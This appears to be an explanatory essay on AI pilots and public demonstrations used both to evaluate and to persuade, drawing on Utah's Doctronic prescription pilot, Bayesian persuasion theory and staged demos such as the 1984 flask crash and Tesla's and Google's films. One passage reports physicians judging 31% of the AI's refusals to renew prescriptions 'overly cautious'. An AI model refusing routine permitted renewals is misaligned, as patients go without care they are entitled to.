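# AI pilots that serve as both evaluation and public persuasion

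## What pilots and demos are for, and what they could show

A pilot is a limited deployment of a new product or policy under real conditions, usually in a few places and for a fixed period, before anyone decides whether to extend it. Companies that build AI systems run pilots to learn how the systems behave outside the laboratory and to win over customers, regulators and the public. Often one pilot has to serve both purposes. In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, in a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Department of Commerce promised in a press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), that its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would "rigorously evaluate" the system's safety protocols, its effectiveness and the experience of patients.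 The next sentence gave the pilot's aim as "to demonstrate that safe, well-regulated AI can improve adherence" (patients keeping up with their medicines), prevent hospital visits and cut spending. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, hoped in the same release that other states would follow. Somebody who sets out to demonstrate a benefit has already decided what the result should be, whereas an evaluation could also find no benefit.

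Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and Doctronic's AI may renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed. Human review decreases in three phases. A licensed practitioner first authorises every renewal, then the company checks 10% of cases, and finally it checks a random sample.

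After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received two monthly reports from the company, knew of no serious safety incidents and did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits". Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, which were released in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review.

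The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that the state should suspend the pilot at once. The board said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and that every refill calls for fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) denied promoting any private company and described each such agreement as "a controlled test to assess safety and governance practices". Its January release had called the partnership groundbreaking and quoted two of the company's founders. In October the state launched more clinical pilots, this time with outside evaluators, as Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). In November it posted draft legislation on clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the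 rules of engagement* (2026) describes as the next step after the pilot.

Utah's scheme is a developer-run pilot, meaning a limited real-world deployment in which the system's maker chooses, pays for, runs or reports a large part of the test. Doctronic proposed the scheme to the state, its doctors judged the cases and it writes the monthly reports, although the state can require changes. In a public demonstration, a company arranges for an audience to see its system produce a particular result, as when a carmaker drives journalists along a route it has rehearsed. In practice the two overlap, because a company can invite camera crews to a pilot.

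### The purposes of a pilot

Governments used pilots for both evaluation and persuasion well before AI companies did. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) examined three large English health and social care pilots from the 2000s, using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. It distinguished four purposes. Officials may run a pilot as an experiment to measure whether a policy works, which assumes equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about whether the new policy is better than the old one. They may run it as early implementation, the first stage of a national programme. They may run it as a demonstration, choosing the most capable places to show others how to do it, "like the expert chef doing a cooking demonstration". Or they may run it to learn how to make an unfinished policy work. Persuasion played a part in all four, and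 the study concluded that policy-makers appeared to use the pilots mainly to promote policies the government already favoured.

Their clearest case is the Whole System Demonstrators, a test of telehealth, the remote monitoring of symptoms such as high blood pressure. The health department commissioned a randomised trial with over 6,000 participants at three sites. Some local managers had applied because they expected their sites to be showcases. Two of the sites already had experience with the technology, but the trial's rules barred them from enrolling their existing users. During the trial, the department also paid for a network that encouraged the health service to consider investing in telehealth. The department was therefore promoting telehealth while still testing whether it worked. Interviewees told the researchers that a key motive for running such an ambitious trial was to convince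 sceptical professionals.

Another of the pilots began as a nearly ideal experiment. Officials gave randomly chosen social care users a budget to buy their own services, and deliberately included badly rated local authorities among the thirteen sites. Less than a year in, a new minister became convinced of the idea and announced that it would become national policy. Staff then had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to the control group why they could not have a budget yet. In the third pilot, a set of projects to keep older people out of hospital, the department first asked for a study of what could be learned locally, then demanded proof of impact when it was too late to select control groups.

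These three cases come from one country, and their sponsors were ministries, not firms. But they were among the more careful government pilots, with independent academic evaluators in every case, and the mixed motives still affected their design. A company has the same motives and also has revenue at stake.

The purposes conflict even over ordinary decisions, such as where to run the pilot. Anyone measuring an effect wants typical sites, including weak ones, while anyone seeking support wants the site where the pilot will go best. Adam Oskowitz, another Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company picked Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", a scheme that relaxes the rules for supervised tests. That is a sensible way to get a first pilot running, but a poor way to find out how the system would perform under a less experienced regulator.

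A team looking for faults should repair each one as it appears, but a team measuring an effect has to keep the system unchanged during the test, or its result will be an average over several different versions. Doctronic's reviewing physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals to renew "overly cautious", and Oskowitz said the company could tune it to approve more. If it does, the 91% agreement figure will apply only to the earlier version.

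The two purposes also call for different cases. Finding faults requires awkward patients and people trying to break the system, while a showcase needs routine patients. Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its list for safety, which was a good reason, but its results come from the easier part of the job.

There is nothing wrong with a pilot winning support because its results are good. *Piloting digital technologies in a health or care service*, guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) last reviewed in October 2024, tells health services to set the scope, the end date, the roles of service and developer, and "clear criteria for success or failure" before they start. A service that does this can measure first and persuade afterwards. But the guidance also says that piloting "gives stakeholders confidence that the technology creates benefits in your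 setting", which is true only if the pilot succeeds.

### The case for letting developers run them

The developer is often the only party that can run the test. It has the logs, understands the failures, and can fix the system the same day. Outside researchers may wait months for access and can rarely change anything once they have it. A full academic trial can take years, and by then the company has usually replaced the model. A developer with millions of customers can also detect a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, which no university team will. A cautious pilot can protect people while the developer learns from it. In the first phase in Utah, a practitioner reviews each of the system's decisions before it reaches the patient, so a bad recommendation should lead only to a delay and a correction.

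Above all, real use reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI has made this a guiding principle, which it calls iterative deployment, and releases systems in steps so that it can learn from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the purposes are to understand safety and misuse better, to "give society time to adapt to changes" and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a strong example of a pilot finding faults. It reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

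Iterative deployment assumes, as OpenAI explains, that AI improves along a continuous path. If it does, today's system resembles tomorrow's, and the way to make the next one safe is to study the current one. If dangerous abilities arrive in a jump, developers learn much less from practice on weaker systems, and holding a system back may be wiser. OpenAI once reasoned that way, when it at first withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A critic can therefore accept everything OpenAI learned from its pilots and still doubt that the lessons apply to later models.

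The aim of giving society time to adapt is harder to classify. Adapting can mean that schools, courts and security teams prepare for coming changes, which is useful, or that people get used to a product because it is already there. A company may reasonably want both, but a deployment meant to change how people feel about AI is a poor way to measure those feelings.

### It works, it is safe, people accept it

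Companies and officials use pilots to support three different claims, and the evidence for one does little to support the others. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) separate these claims more strictly than most. Theirs is a position paper on standards for machine-learning projects with charities and public agencies, and it reports no experiment. A pilot test, in their account, is a first and usually small deployment that assesses whether a system is feasible to run, whether participants find it acceptable and what practical obstacles lie ahead. It suits this purpose because the team can change things quickly and has not committed to a fixed list of outcomes. For the same reasons, they argue, its data are "typically inappropriate to draw rigorous conclusions regarding effectiveness". They want the main claims of a pilot study limited to feasibility,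 obstacles and plans for the next version.

For teams that want to claim an effect, Wilder and Zhou ask for random assignment where possible, a public plan written before data collection, a sample large enough to detect a plausible effect, and outcomes with a known link to people's welfare. Where random assignment isn't possible, they warn against simply comparing results before and after launch. In their example, an organisation's results were already improving before it introduced a new system. A before-and-after comparison would make the system look beneficial, even though results would have been better still if the earlier trend had continued. A small pilot can support a claim about effects if it has a comparison group, a fixed plan and enough participants.

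"It works" means that people do better with the system than they would have done without it. A study has internal validity if it measures that difference correctly among the people it studied, and external validity if the result also holds for other people and places. The agreement figures from Utah are evidence that the system decides much as Doctronic's physicians do. They don't measure whether patients miss fewer doses, which would require a comparison with similar patients who renew in the ordinary way. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to explain how measures like this, which a platform happens to record, relate to anyone's welfare.

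Harms may be rare, so a short record without any is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a system seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first 100 cases. The Utah record is also limited because, during the first phase, it reflects the combined performance of the system and a physician. The state and its medical board disagree about a proposal to remove the physician from most cases.

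Acceptance means that people say they approve of a system or are willing to use it. This differs from consenting to its deployment around them, and the licensing board's complaint was that nobody had asked. Even among users, approval is hard to measure. One problem is self-selection, which occurs when people choose to join a study and so differ from those who don't. The patients who renew through Doctronic were willing to try it, so their satisfaction doesn't show how satisfied everyone else would be. Another problem is a demand effect, in which participants change what they say or do because of what they think the researcher wants to hear. This is an obvious worry when the company that made the product also asks the questions.

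A conflict of interest bears on all three claims. It exists when someone who designs, runs, judges or reports the study has a stake in the result, and it can affect a study without any dishonesty, through choices that each look reasonable. Doctronic's five-month results include the 91% agreement figure and a higher one of 97%, the share of the system's renewal recommendations that either a first or a second physician found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The check would have been fair if a second physician had also reviewed some of the approvals.

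## When the party that wants approval designs the test

Openness may not be enough to fix problems such as the one-sided second review in Doctronic's pilot. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proved that a developer can gain a great deal from designing the test, even if it publishes the design in advance, reports every result truthfully, and faces a careful regulator who allows for its motives. The theory is about persuading Bayesians, people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and make no mistakes in doing so. The paper's example is a prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then tell the judge every result. The numbers in that example also work for a pilot.

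### A pilot that 60% of systems pass

A regulator thinks a new system has a 30% chance of being safe, and will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. Without further evidence, it refuses. A perfect test would pass only safe systems, so the developer would win approval 30% of the time. The developer can win approval more often with a test that safe systems always pass and unsafe systems pass with probability 3/7, or about 43%.

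Imagine 100 such systems. The 30 safe ones all pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. That makes 60 passes, half of them by safe systems:

P(safe | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A pass therefore raises the chance that a system is safe from 30% to exactly 50%, and the regulator approves it. The regulator approves 60 of every 100 systems, even though it knows that 70 are unsafe and that the developer chose the pilot to maximize approvals.

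The developer can't push any further. If unsafe systems passed with probability 4/7, there would be 70 passes, only 43% of them by safe systems, and the regulator would refuse them all. In the best design for the developer, a fail proves that the system is unsafe, while a pass leaves the regulator exactly undecided. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided judge does what the prosecutor wants.)

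Nobody has deceived this regulator, since its 50% confidence in a system that passes is correct, but the pilot has not increased the number of correct decisions it makes. Without a pilot, it would refuse all 100 systems and be right about 70 of them. With the pilot, it is right about 30 of its 60 approvals and all 40 of its refusals, also 70 in total. A perfect test would have made it right about all 100.

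A regulator that mistakes the pilot for a perfect test is much worse off. It treats a pass as proof of safety when a system that passes is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and it may then drop its monitoring or allow wider use. Suppose it wanted 90% confidence before approving a system. It would refuse every system, pass or fail, if it understood the design, but would approve 60 systems, 30 of them unsafe, if it trusted the result.

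A short pilot is enough to give an unsafe system a pass rate of 3/7. Suppose an unsafe system makes a serious error in 1% of cases, a safe system makes none, and a system passes if it completes the pilot without a serious error. An unsafe system then has a 43% chance of passing a pilot of 85 cases. Over 300 cases, its chance falls to about 5%, and a pass would raise the probability of safety to about 90%. Leaving out difficult cases has the same effect as shortening the pilot, because it lowers the error rate. The developer needn't know whether its system is safe or intend to weaken the test. For example, a company that stops at 85 cases to save money produces the same weak evidence.

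The trick works because the regulator's decision is yes or no. The regulator would have refused without a pilot, so a failed one leaves the developer no worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a case where a politician chooses a policy from a continuous range and a lobbyist pays for a study. The lobbyist does best with either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how closely their interests align.

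The theory also assumes a passive regulator, which has no other source of information and, unlike a real regulator, can't ask for a longer pilot. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge left exactly undecided would gain from even a little more evidence, which is a good argument for an independent check after a developer's pilot succeeds. They add in a footnote that a judge who could commit in advance to acquit whenever any doubt remained would force the prosecutor to reveal everything. Such a rule is hard to keep, since it means rejecting systems that are probably safe.

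### Choosing the subjects

So far the regulator has known the whole design. A developer usually also knows things that outsiders don't, such as which clinic has the easiest patients, and can act on them unseen. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, studied what happens when it does. They start from the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers draw a representative sample, assign people at random to a treatment group or an untreated control group, and compare outcomes they defined at the outset. A researcher who wants approval can depart from this in three ways:

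- **Selective sampling** means running the trial where the treatment works best. Opower, an energy-saving company, held its first trials at sites with unusually large effects.
- **Selective assignment** means putting the people who would do well anyway into the treatment group.
- **Selective reporting** means running more than one experiment and publishing the most favourable.

In the model, the treatment either works or does nothing in each of two cities, Milan and Copenhagen. Where it works, it adds one point to a person's health, which without treatment is either 0 or 1. The trial reports the health of one treated person, so the result is 0, 1 or 2. The evaluator approves the treatment if the expected average effect across both cities reaches its threshold. It can't see whether the researcher has manipulated the trial, but it knows this is possible and discounts the result accordingly.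 The table gives the figures when every possibility has even odds.

| What the researcher does | Chance of a 2 | Expected effect after a 2 | Chance of a 0 | Expected effect after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an honest trial | 25% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Picks the more promising city | 37.5% | 0.67 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Treats the healthier person | 37.5% | 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| Runs a trial in each city and reports the better | 44% | 0.71 | 6% | 0 |

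Every manipulation makes the top result, a 2, more common. A demanding evaluator with a threshold of 0.7 approves after an honest trial if the result is 2. If the researcher can pick the city, a 2 is worth only 0.67, because success in a hand-picked city is weak evidence about the other one. The evaluator then never approves, and both sides lose. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis, and the researcher would be better off if a strict procedure made cheating impossible. Selective reporting also hurts this evaluator. It still approves after a 2, and does so more often, but each approval is worth so much less that the evaluator loses overall.

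Selective assignment, surprisingly, helps a demanding evaluator. Only a healthy person who receives a working treatment can reach 2, so the researcher can't fake that result by choosing healthy people. Choosing them makes a working treatment more likely to produce a 2. But a healthy person who receives a useless treatment stays at 1, so a 1 is now more likely to reflect good health alone, and the expected effect after it drops from 0.5 to 0.375. This doesn't hurt a demanding evaluator, which would have refused after a 1 anyway.

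A lenient evaluator, with a threshold below 0.5, gains from selective sampling because a bad result becomes more convincing. If the researcher chose the city and the result was still 0, the treatment works in neither city. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.2 would have approved even after a 0 in an honest trial, but it correctly refuses after a 0 under selective sampling. By the same reasoning, a regulator that already leans towards an AI system should take a failure very seriously if the developer chose the site.

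I would not put much weight on the finding about selective assignment. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) replaced the 0s and 1s with a wide range of possible distributions and had the researcher report the best results from a larger pool. Whether the evaluator gained depended on the shape of the random variation in the data. With a bell curve, where extreme values are rare, the best of many draws falls in a fairly predictable range, so an evaluator who knows the number of draws can correct for the selection. With an exponential distribution, where extreme values are more common, the evaluator always loses. Uncertainty about the number of draws also tends to hurt the evaluator, and someone outside a company's pilot will seldom know that number.

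### Randomisation as a way to settle disputes

Researchers randomise trials to guard against selective assignment. Di Tillio and colleagues argue that randomisation grew out of disputes between rivals who didn't trust each other. Many early experiments were meant to prove a point. In the Bible, Daniel proposes a ten-day comparison between his diet of pulses and water and the king's meat and wine. He picks the subjects, including himself, and his side wins the comparison, which rests on a judgement of who looks healthier.

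The physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont proposed a fairer test in a text of 1662. He and his opponents would take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and similar illnesses and divide them into two groups by casting lots. He would treat his group without bloodletting, his opponents would treat theirs as they saw fit, and they would count the funerals in each. Each side would stake 300 florins. Both sides wanted the healthier patients, so casting lots was the natural way to divide them. This also made the comparison informative, though it is unclear whether anyone understood that at the time. It is also unclear whether the contest ever took place.

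By the 1940s, trial designers were guarding against bias from their own doctors. In the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill put each random assignment in a sealed envelope, which staff opened only after they had accepted the patient. Otherwise, a doctor who knew that the next patient would get the drug might, even unconsciously, admit a stronger one. Investigators in later trials found ways around the envelopes, for instance by holding them up to a light. Research cited by Di Tillio and colleagues found that trials with poorly concealed assignments reported effects about 40% larger than properly randomised trials did. Even proper randomisation doesn't stop a developer from choosing a favourable site, such as the best clinic in the country.

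### Evaluators in the laboratory

In these models the evaluator always works out what the researcher is doing. In a Montreal laboratory, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) checked whether people do this too. Their paper, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, shares its main title with the theory it tests. They tested only selective sampling, which they described to the players as a game with balls and bins.

Each of two bins held 50 balls of a single colour, with even odds of red or blue. The "project" was worth one point per red ball, for a total of 0, 50 or 100. The player in the researcher's role chose one bin to open and earned 100 points if the evaluator accepted the project. The evaluator could accept it or keep a sure sum of 10, 40 or 70 points, which acted as the approval threshold. For 30 rounds, the researchers chose without knowing either bin's colour. For another 30, they received a private message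 with the colour of one bin. Their best strategy was to open that bin if it was red and the other if it was blue. Eighteen pairs played this way, and another 18 evaluators faced a computer that always followed that strategy.

The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted. They followed the best strategy in 83.9% of their choices, and a third of them always did.

The evaluators did less well. A red bin means that the project is worth 75 points on average when the researcher chooses blind, but only 67 when the researcher is selecting. Evaluators holding 70 points should therefore accept the project after seeing a red bin only if the choice was blind. They accepted 51% of the time when it was blind and 46% when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance. Evaluators with 10 points also accepted too often when the researcher was selecting. In that case, a blue bin means that the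 other bin is blue too and the project is worthless, but they still accepted 43% of the time.

The evaluators who faced the computer adjusted more. With 70 points, their acceptance of red bins fell from 65% to 46% once selection began. With 10 points, their acceptance of blue bins fell from 88% to 37%. This suggests that some of the evaluators' difficulty came from not knowing how a human opponent would play, although direct comparisons of the human and computer sessions mostly found no significant difference. Even against a computer with a fixed strategy, nearly half the demanding evaluators' responses to a red bin were wrong.

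The theory was most clearly wrong about who gains from the power to select. It predicted that researchers would lose when facing evaluators with 10 or 70 points, but their expected approval rate rose from 29% to 34% with the most demanding evaluators and from 59% to 65% with the middle group, and barely changed with the most lenient. The evaluators' results went in the predicted direction, with gains from the researchers' selection at 10 and 40 points and a small loss at 70.

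In theory, the credibility crisis should make a developer facing a sceptical regulator want strict rules, because nobody will believe its results without them. In the laboratory, the sceptics didn't discount the researchers' results enough, so the researchers had no such reason to commit to strict rules. The experiment was small, and professional regulators might do better than its evaluators because they have more time and expert advice. But in a later experiment, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024) similarly found that some people partly neglected that the evidence they saw had been selected. The paper also concluded that choosing which evidence to show often distorts communication more than hiding evidence does.

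### When a developer reports nothing

An audience can also learn from what a developer leaves out. If a company could easily prove that its system did well but keeps quiet, the system probably did badly. Economists call the full version of this argument unravelling, and Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested it with a simple game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and must either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more if the guess is high, and the receiver earns more if it is accurate.

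Suppose receivers at first treat silence as average and guess 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 then do better by revealing their number. Silence now implies a number from 1 to 3, so receivers guess 2, and senders with a 3 reveal theirs. Receivers lower their guess to 1.5, and senders with a 2 do the same. In the end only senders with a 1 stay silent, and receivers know that silence means a 1.

When 212 students at New York University played the game, the unravelling stopped partway. Senders nearly always revealed a 4 or a 5 and revealed a 3 in 89% of cases, but revealed a 2 only 41% of the time. Hidden numbers averaged 1.58, while receivers' guesses averaged 2.02. Because receivers overestimated hidden numbers, a sender with a 2 had little to gain by revealing it.

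Treating a missing pilot result as a fail can achieve much of what a duty to publish would. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their findings still hold if the developer may withhold a result, as long as the regulator knows which test the developer chose and can verify whatever the developer reports, because a rational regulator will assume that a missing result is a fail. Utah's officials know that Doctronic's pilot is running and receive monthly reports on it, so they would notice if one didn't arrive.

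The argument fails when outsiders don't know which tests the developer ran. If the developer reports nothing, the result may have been bad, or there may have been no test. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied a developer whose testing sometimes produces no evidence, so it can hide a bad result by pretending to have no evidence. When testing is unreliable enough, the developer's best choice is a pass/fail test, which also conceals how narrowly the system passed. A developer can also avoid having a bad result to withhold by not measuring something, such as how many doses its patients miss.

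Hidden tests also make a developer's published results less reliable. If a developer can run the earlier pilot, which unsafe systems pass with probability 3/7, up to three times and report only a pass, an unsafe system has an 81% chance of passing at least once, assuming the results are independent. A reported pass then implies a 35% chance that the system is safe, instead of 50%. A regulator who knew this would refuse approval, but one who believed there had been only one pilot would approve 87% of the time.

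Secret testing can sometimes benefit a regulator who already leans towards approval. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares hidden and observable testing of a product that a decision maker might withdraw for safety reasons. The tester can exploit secrecy only if the decision maker already leans towards keeping the product, and in that case, under some conditions, both sides are better off than with observable tests.

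AI companies can already curate the benchmark scores and "model cards" (short documents describing a model and its tests) that they publish voluntarily, as *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out. A reporting template called *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about whether anyone evaluated earlier versions of the model without reporting it, when each test took place, and who saw the results first. The answers would help only if outsiders could check them, since a developer willing to hide a failed pilot could also leave it off the form. But the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that this kind of information is useful. Telling receivers the average of the numbers that senders had revealed made no difference to their guesses. When the researchers told them how often senders had revealed and withheld each number, the guesses improved and senders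 disclosed more.

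## Public demonstrations

People who watch a public demonstration usually see one run, at a time and place the company picked, and don't know how many runs came before it. In 1984, British and American engineers each staged a crash to show that a technology was safe. Only one of the crashes went to plan, and both proved less than they seemed to on television.

### A train and a nuclear flask

The Central Electricity Generating Board, which generated electricity for England and Wales, sent its spent nuclear fuel by rail to the reprocessing plant at Sellafield. The fuel travelled in heavy steel containers called flasks. International rules required each design to withstand a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface, a shorter drop onto a steel bar, half an hour in a fire at 800°C, and immersion in water. The Board had relied mainly on scale models and calculations to show that its flasks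 met these requirements. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* reports that critics wanted to see a full-size flask tested, and that the Board had resisted because of the cost.

In March 1984 the Board gave in and dropped a full-size flask in public. The flask passed easily, but a museum curator quoted in Learn's *Britain Deliberately Crashed a Train Into a Nuclear Flask at 100 MPH* remembers that people still didn't believe the flasks were safe. So on 17 July the Board laid the same flask, with a new lid, across a test track in Leicestershire and sent an unmanned train into it at 100 miles an hour, in front of about 1,500 guests. The crash wrecked the locomotive and threw the flask some 55 metres. The pressure in the flask fell by barely enough for the gauge to register, so it lost at most half a litre of water and perhaps none. Collins and Pinch (2002)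 report in *Crash!* that Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, told the cameras that anyone still unconvinced was "not going to be convinced by anything".

The Central Electricity Generating Board had little doubt about the result beforehand. Its brochure for guests, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), described the event as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" but a dramatic demonstration of the Board's confidence. The Board's engineers had already crashed a model locomotive into model flasks, and every flask had stayed sealed. They also predicted that the peak force on the real flask would be about half that of the nine-metre drop. The actual force was even lower. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) gives 29 meganewtons for the crash and 75 for the drop.

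The train crash looked terrifying, but it was much gentler on the flask than the drop test that had failed to impress people four months earlier. A locomotive crumples on impact, which softens the blow, while the anvil under the falling flask hardly gave way. Viewers at home would have had no reason to guess this, but an engineer could take it as good news, since it suggested that the official drop test was harsher than a very bad train crash.

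The Board called the flask's place on the track "the worst imaginable position". Greenpeace objected that a rigid bridge abutment would have done more damage than a locomotive, according to Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied the crash. The drop test partly addresses this objection, because a flask dropped nine metres lands at about 30 miles an hour. But trains go faster than that, and the engineers' own survey of the routes, summarised by Tso and colleagues, listed tunnel and bridge abutments among the significant hazards.

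The crash also didn't test the flask in a long fire. Greenpeace UK's *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006), a review by the consulting engineer John Large, argued that a prolonged fire was the most direct way for a British flask to fail, especially in a tunnel, where the fire could outlast the half-hour official test. The review also pointed out that the flasks for Britain's newer gas-cooled reactors had walls about 90 mm thick, compared with about 280 mm for the type in the crash. Greenpeace commissioned the review and opposed nuclear power, so it too had a stake in the answer. But the gaps the review described were real, and more train crashes with the thicker flask would not have filled them.

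The Board also used a new flask, which was sensible because a used one would have needed workshops licensed for radioactive material. The crash therefore gave no evidence about a flask that had been in service for years.

### An aircraft that caught fire

The American crash was meant to show off anti-misting kerosene, a safer jet fuel. When a crash breaks open an airliner's fuel tanks, the fuel can spray out as a mist and ignite in a fireball. Anti-misting kerosene contains a polymer that makes this less likely. It had done well in small-scale tests, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering whether to make airlines use it. On 1 December 1984, the FAA and NASA filled an old Boeing 720 with the fuel and crashed it by remote control in the California desert, with dummies in the seats.

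The aircraft was supposed to land on its belly with its wings level, then slide into steel posts that would slice open the fuel tanks. Its speed and rate of descent were about right, but the left wing dropped, an engine hit the ground 410 feet short of the target, and the aircraft slewed sideways. An engine on the right wing struck one of the posts, and the fuel ignited within a fraction of a second. Flames engulfed the fuselage, and firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

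The two agencies described the result differently. The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) says the fuel gave "limited, although still significant, protection". It says the outside fire died down within nine seconds and did little damage to the fuselage, and attributes the later damage to burning fuel that entered through holes the posts had made. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) says the test showed that the fuel was ineffective at reducing the spread or intensity of fire. The FAA dropped its plans to require the additive.

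A second crash under the same conditions with ordinary fuel would have helped, because without one nobody could say how much worse the fire might have been. The FAA did plan to recreate the conditions in smaller tests and to check old accident reports for the share of survivable crashes that resembled this one. If engines rarely break up next to leaking fuel, the additive might have saved many lives despite the fireball. But real crashes are messy, and a fuel that works only when an aircraft lands straight would be a poor one to force on every airline.

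### Experiments and displays

Collins used these two crashes in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988) to distinguish experiments from displays. In an experiment, the result is in doubt. Specialists may disagree about whether it was done properly, and can take years to settle what it showed. In a display, the performer knows what should happen and has arranged things so that it will. A display can still be honest, as when a chemistry teacher drops sodium into water to show students a known reaction.

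The train crash was a display. The aircraft crash was harder to classify. Its sponsors had real research questions, and the equipment had been tested on 14 earlier flights, but they called the crash a demonstration and expected the fuel to work. When the fuel burned, they had to treat the crash as an experiment and argue about what had gone wrong. If the landing had gone to plan, the film would probably have persuaded people that the fuel worked, even though it showed only one crash, with nothing to compare it with.

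Viewers can't easily tell the difference because most of it lies in the preparation, and they don't see the model tests, rejected locations or rehearsals. They also tend not to know which technical details matter, such as whether the object that hits the flask is soft or rigid. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans argued in 2002 that people without technical training can still judge some things about a claim, including the speaker's record and whether the claim looks self-serving. These judgements are a useful but limited defence. They would have given a viewer in 1984 reason to be wary of the Board, but would not have led them to ask about tunnel fires.

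### Films of AI systems

A film gives the performer even more control than a live crash, because an editor can remove the failures. In October 2016 Tesla released a film of a car driving through California to the company's offices. An opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (Reuters, 2023) reports how Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, described the filming in 2022 testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He testified that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in 3D beforehand, which customers' cars could not do. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the film was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy.

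Google's December 2023 film *Hands-on with Gemini* appeared to show its Gemini model watching a person's hands and talking about what it saw. Google told Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the film, Gemini seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the moving hand, but Google's blog post about making the film showed that the model had received three pictures of the hand together and a hint that this was a game. A note under the film disclosed that Google had shortened the answers and cut the delays, but not that the conversation had never taken place in that form.

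Tesla's car did drive the route, but the film gave viewers a false impression of how widely the car could do the same. Google's film misrepresented what the model had done. Knowing the number of takes would have helped viewers judge Tesla's film, but they would have needed the original prompts to judge Google's.

A live demonstration avoids some of these problems. In September 2025 Meta invited a chef to cook on stage with help from the AI assistant in its smart glasses. The assistant skipped the first steps of the recipe and repeatedly told him he had already done them. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, later said the chef's command had activated the assistant in every pair of Meta's glasses in the building and overloaded the server. He said this hadn't happened in rehearsal because fewer people were there. TechCrunch quoted him calling it "a demo fail" and not a failure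 of the product.

He may well have been right. The FAA also had a good explanation for its fireball. But if the demonstration had gone well, Meta would surely have credited the product. A company that credits the product for a success and blames the event for a failure has set up a test the product can't fail. It could avoid this by saying beforehand what would count as a failure.

### From one success to a success rate

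If a robot folds a shirt on film without tricks, then it can fold a shirt. Sometimes that is all anyone needs to know, especially if experts had thought it impossible. But the film gives little evidence of how often the robot succeeds. If a robot fails nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, a crew that films 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of recording at least one success.

Viewers may not know whether a person is controlling a robot. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a household robot made by 1X, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. 1X was open about this, but someone who saw only a clip would have had no way to know.

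Some developers now publish success rates, which are much more informative. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. DeepMind called this a proof of concept. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, an outside test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

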